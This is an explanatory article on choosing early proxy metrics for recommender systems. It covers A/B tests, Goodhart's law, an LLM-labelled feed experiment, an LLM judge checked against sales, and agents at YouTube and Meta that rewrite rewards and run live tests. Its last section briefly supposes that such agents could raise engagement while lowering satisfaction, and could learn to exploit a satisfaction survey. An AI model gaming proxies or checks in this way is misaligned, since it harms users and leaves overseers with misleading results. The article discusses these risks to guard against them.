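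Now the team changes the reward to favour videos that end on a cliffhanger. An A/B test shows that this creates 200 more heavy viewers per 1,000 users, 100 in each column. From the 84% and 66% figures, the team predicts that retention will rise from 75% to 78.6%. But some people tire of cliffhangers, and retention falls by two points in both columns, to 73% overall. The test measured viewing correctly, but the team wrongly assumed that more viewing would cause more people to stay.

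The team could avoid this mistake by comparing people with equal free time, but few services know how much their users have. Statistical adjustment is also unreliable in practice. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which methods based on observed behaviour often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

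A biased prediction can still support good decisions if its direction is usually right. Two organisations at the workshop reported that such metrics led to much the same launch decisions as the long-term outcomes. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest option, the early value of the long-term metric itself.

### Learning from past experiments

Comparing experiments is a safer way to choose an early metric than comparing users. If past changes that raised the metric also raised retention, the metric is more likely to predict how similar changes will affect retention.

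Chance can still create a false relationship between metrics. If the test group happens to include a few more enthusiastic users, clicks and retention both look better even when the change had no effect. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) includes a simulation in which the true effects on two metrics have a correlation of 0.2. The random errors have twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7, so the measured effects have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or about 0.53.

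Running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove this bias. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) explains this and develops corrections. A simple one is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then compare the early metric in one half with retention in the other. This helps because the halves share the true effect but not the chance error.

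Tripuraneni and colleagues, who work at Google, measure the quality of an early metric as

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

where ρ is the correlation between a change's true effects on the early metric and on the long-term outcome. Noise is the variance of the random error in the test, and signal is how much the true effects on the early metric vary between changes. The invented example below shows that the best metric depends on the size of the test.

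| Metric | ρ | Noise/signal in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality with 16 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

They used this measure to combine three early metrics from 307 tests of a real recommender, with weights that depended on the size of each test. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric. The gain is small, but the comparison also shows why choosing a metric for its sensitivity is risky. The most sensitive metric gave a significant result in 37% of tests, but it scored only 0.22 for agreement with the long-term metric's results, compared with 0.67 for the combination.

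Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, found the same trade-off among 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments. Their method looks for combinations of metrics whose sensitivity can't improve without weakening their correlation with the long-term outcome. The resulting metrics were eight times as sensitive as the long-term metric and consistently moved in the same direction as it did.

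At Netflix, Chou studied how to decide when a test measures both an early metric (clicks) and the outcome it stands for (plays). In 15 tests with 50 versions, clicks changed significantly in about 60% of versions and plays in about 25%. Chou bases the decision on a weighted average of the two effects. Clicks get all the weight when each group has fewer than about two million users, 52% at five million (the typical size), and about 10% at 25 million. Under the model's assumptions, this average leads to better decisions than either metric alone.

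The method shifts weight towards plays because a larger test doesn't fix a flawed metric. A change with no effect on plays may still affect clicks, and a larger test is more likely to detect that effect. Under the settings of Chou's simulation, which include a correlation of 0.8 between the two effects, a rule based only on the early metric would launch about 28% of useless changes with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000.

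An early metric used to evaluate a reward may also stop predicting long-term engagement once teams try to raise it, an example of Goodhart's law. Engagement on day 7 may have predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments, but a workshop participant pointed out that a team could raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

Spotify has tried optimising for longer-term outcomes. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender designed to increase how much people listen to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that a related approach greatly increased habitual listening to the recommended items in an A/B test, and that Spotify now uses it in several parts of the app. Sixty days of listening is better evidence of satisfaction than a click, though people can form habits they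 regret.

### Testing a language model's labels on people

Most of these experiments measure activity. Outside researchers can rarely run their own because, as Scientific American notes, only the platforms' owners have access to the algorithms. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's involvement. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

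A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers classed a post as polarising if it had at least four of them. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw at the start.

Both experiments lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, the extension moved polarising posts down in one experiment (727 people) and added more near the top in the other (529 people). Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

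| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to polarising posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. The intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller, but the two experiments had opposite results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The differences in anger and sadness did not persist in the survey afterwards.

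This experiment directly tests a feature extracted by a language model, because the outcome came from people rather than another model. It shows that the feature captures something that affects how people feel about their opponents. The earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram may have found no such effect because their changes were not targeted enough. A chronological feed, for example, can contain just as much hostility as the feed it replaces.

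The result doesn't show that the label would be a safe reward. Nobody trained a policy against it, and people writing posts had no reason to look for hostile wordings it misses. The experiment also can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether it would occur outside an election among people who see little politics. All participants were American Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of their feeds had to be political.

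The experiment also doesn't show that a platform could reduce polarising posts without losing engagement. The researchers found no significant effect on engagement, but the group with fewer polarising posts had 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53 in its control group. That difference of nearly 3% could easily be chance among 727 people. If it were real, a platform would consider it large, since Netflix's test of explanations was big enough to detect a change of 0.2%.

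Participants gave informed consent, which matters because some of them saw posts that made them angrier. The researchers also avoided deleting posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the team, told Northeastern Global News that removing posts could raise concerns about censorship. Platforms' own experiments can also leave users worse off. Facebook's holdout gave randomly chosen people weaker protection against clickbait, and Sigerson and colleagues list withholding a better experience from some users as a drawback of long experiments. A team planning a holdout could limit the effect on users by keeping the group small and deciding in advance which harms would end the test.

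### Checking a judge against sales

A company can also use live results to check a language model judge. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this at Snap in *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising*. Their judge compares each advertised product with products the person has viewed or bought. A product counts as relevant if it matches enough of them, with purchases given more weight than views.

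Zhang and colleagues compared the metric with sales for six methods of finding products to advertise. The share of relevant products had a correlation of 0.97 with the share that the person then bought within a day. But the six methods ranged from choosing products at random to choosing ones the person had already looked at, so they were easy to tell apart. When the researchers compared daily results for two methods, the correlation was only 0.35. The metric also ranked the bestsellers method fifth of the six, although it came third on sales.

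Four A/B tests are closer to how a team would use the metric. In each, a new version scored higher on relevance, and clicks and purchases both rose significantly. However, the size of the gain in relevance predicted the size of the gain in clicks poorly. The largest gain in clicks (0.35%) came in the test with the second-smallest gain in relevance.

All four versions succeeded, so a rule that always predicted success would have done just as well. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) warns of the same problem with judges that predict which of two web pages will win an A/B test. Published collections of these tests contain mostly successful changes, so a judge that always picks the new page is right about 75–85% of the time. To show that its metric can prevent bad launches, Snap would also need to test some versions that the judge scores lower. Even that would only show whether the judge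 predicts sales, not whether buyers are happy with what they bought.

### Agents that write the reward and run the test

Engineers have traditionally chosen which rewards to test. At YouTube, language model agents now do much of this work, as Wang and colleagues describe:

1. An agent searches user logs for patterns, such as a tendency for shared videos to have higher watch time.
2. It rewrites the code that computes R and starts training a model on the new reward.
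3. It scores the model by a separate measure, such as how well its predictions match which videos people watch for a long time. Training error would not be a fair comparison, because some rewards are easier to predict than others.
4. Another agent ranks the candidates, using past live results as well as these scores, and runs A/B tests on the best.
5. The live results go into a shared record that both agents read before proposing more changes.

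Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. The table shows the effects of two changes to the reward on metrics the paper doesn't name, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Metric for all of YouTube | Metric for the part of YouTube tested |
|---|---|---|
| New formula, including a signal of whether the user is actively engaging | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
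| New values for four settings in the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

Engineers had spent several months tuning the reward's settings without improving both metrics. The agent improved both in two weeks. The team now runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, up from roughly one to ten when people did the work.

At Meta, a system called CORAL adjusts a live recommender in three-day cycles (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, *CORAL*, 2026). It sets how many candidate videos each source may contribute, or how much computing power to use for each group of users, but it does not change the reward. A language model proposes changes based on recent statistics and the results of its last three cycles, and a separate program keeps the total within budget.

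CORAL's second round of changes to a video service overcorrected and had no significant effect. After several more cycles, sessions rose by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%, at no extra serving cost. On another service, CORAL saved millions of dollars a year in computing costs without a significant change in engagement. People supervise the system, but Azhar and colleagues expect automatic limits to replace more of that supervision over time.

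These agents are good at raising the metrics they are given, which is a problem if those metrics are proxies. CORAL's operators set engagement as the objective, and a session counts if the person views at least one video, whether or not they enjoy it. YouTube's live tests can rule out a reward that lowers the company's metrics, but not one that raises them while making people less satisfied. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, making videos more "moreish" can lengthen viewing while lowering welfare. An agent optimizing for longer viewing would treat each such change as a success, and faster testing would let it make more of them.

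Short cycles add a bias against changes that take time to pay off. If a ranking change takes a month to reach half its full effect on daily use, and approaches the full effect exponentially, only about 7% of the effect appears in the first three days. CORAL's memory covers only about nine days of results. If a similar agent had controlled YouTube's ranking of "trashy" videos, it would probably have reversed the change when watch time fell, long before the benefit appeared.

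Testing many candidates also means that some will appear to work by chance. Suppose a platform tests 100 changes that have no effect, and each result has a standard error of 0.015 percentage points, about the precision of the YouTube-wide results. The best of them will appear to raise the metric by about 0.04% on average, not far below the gains in the table. Testing each apparent winner again on new users would expose most of the false ones.

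Teams often add guardrails, which are metrics that a change must not make worse. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports several for another system that proposes recommendation strategies and tests them on 10% of live traffic. But guardrails based on clicks or watch time can't protect user satisfaction if nobody measures satisfaction. A team could survey a random sample of users in every test and block any change that lowers their satisfaction ratings. It should also keep a long-run holdout whose results the agent never sees, because the agent could learn which changes pass the survey and start to exploit the survey too.
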